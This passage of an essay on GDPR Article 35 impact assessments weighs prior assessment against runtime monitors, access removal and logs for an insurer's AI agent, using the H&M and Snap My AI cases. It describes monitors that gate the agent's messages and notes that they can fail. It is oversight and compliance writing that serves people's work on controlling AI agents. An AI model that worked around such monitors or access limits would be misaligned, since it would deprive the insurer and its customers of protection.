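At H&M, team leaders recorded diagnoses after conversations about sick leave, and up to 50 managers could read some of the notes. If all those managers had permission, software that checked access rights would have found nothing wrong. Somebody needed to consider a less intrusive design beforehand by asking whether team leaders should record diagnoses at all.

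A prior assessment achieves this only if someone reads it. Four versions of Snap's DPIA recorded that the risk to users aged 13 to 17 remained high after safeguards, which should have led Snap to consult the ICO. Snap later said it had meant "medium" and nobody on the team had noticed the mistake, which the ICO accepted. In *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, Boardman suggests using software to flag every assessment that records a high remaining risk, so automatic checks may help with prior assessments too.

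Runtime controls and the prior assessment both help prevent irreversible disclosures. A gate can stop an email before it is sent, but only if the software recognises the data, and current monitors' error rates make that uncertain. If the insurer removes the agent's access to the old claims notes, the agent cannot disclose them even if the monitor fails. The insurer can do this at any time, but must do it before launch to protect the first customer.

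Runtime controls can respond to facts that did not exist when the insurer wrote the DPIA. If a customer objects to a use of her data, or a supplier starts processing data in another country, a monitor with current information can apply the change to the next message. If the husband asks who has received his medical history, the insurer needs the log to answer him, because the DPIA describes types of disclosure and doesn't record what happened on his claim.

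### Could the monitor's settings and logs count as part of the DPIA?

If the settings and logs were part of the DPIA, the insurer could update its assessment almost continuously. No court or authority seems to have decided whether an agent's settings and logs can be part of a DPIA, so the answer has to come from the wording of Article 35 and the closest decision, which concerned Snap.

There is a good case for including the settings in the prior assessment, because they exist before launch and Article 35(7)(d) requires the assessment to include "mechanisms to ensure the protection of personal data". Snap's fifth DPIA described such a mechanism. Employees could see My AI conversations only after individual approval and for a short time, and the system logged their access and revoked it automatically. The ICO treated this account of who could see the data as an essential part of describing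 the processing.

Attaching a configuration file would not be enough, though. In earlier versions of its DPIA, Snap said that its policies on minimisation and purpose limitation virtually eliminated one risk, without explaining what the policies were or how they worked. The ICO provisionally objected, and Boardman concludes that a DPIA should not refer to outside documents without explaining their content or effect. The insurer should therefore describe in plain language what each group of rules does and which risk it reduces, and identify the exact version of the settings in an annex. It must also assess necessity and risk separately, since a rule that permits a telephone number does not show why a repairer needs it.

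Logs are harder to include in a prior assessment, because a disclosure can't be logged until it happens. The DPIA can include logs from tests with invented claims as evidence that the safeguards work. Logs of real claims belong to the later review under Article 35(11) and help demonstrate compliance, but they may come too late to prevent harm. At 40,000 claims a year, a team that reviews the log once a week could find a faulty rule only after the agent has handled about 770 claims.

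Article 35 requires a judgement on necessity and proportionality. A runtime gate only looks up a rule and carries out a decision that the controller should already have made. A defender of runtime controls might argue that each data flow is a separate act of processing, so the gate's check does come "prior to the processing". Even so, the check does not include the judgement that Article 35 requires.

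If the insurer launches in stages, logs from one stage can still support the assessment of the next. Snap released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all British users on 19 April. It dated its first DPIA three days before the first release and its second six days before the full one. The insurer could similarly use three months of logged drafts to update its DPIA before it lets the agent send messages by itself. The drafting stage would need its own assessment before it began.

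The insurer also needs a finished version for each of those dates. When the ICO first asked for the My AI assessment, Snap declined to share it because it was a "live document" that was still being updated. The ICO then formally demanded every version. It eventually accepted one that Snap had written nine months after the first release, which removed the grounds for an order about future processing. Boardman notes that this doesn't apply to penalties for past processing, such as fines and reprimands. An insurer that fills the gaps in its DPIA from its logs could therefore still be penalized for the months before it did so.
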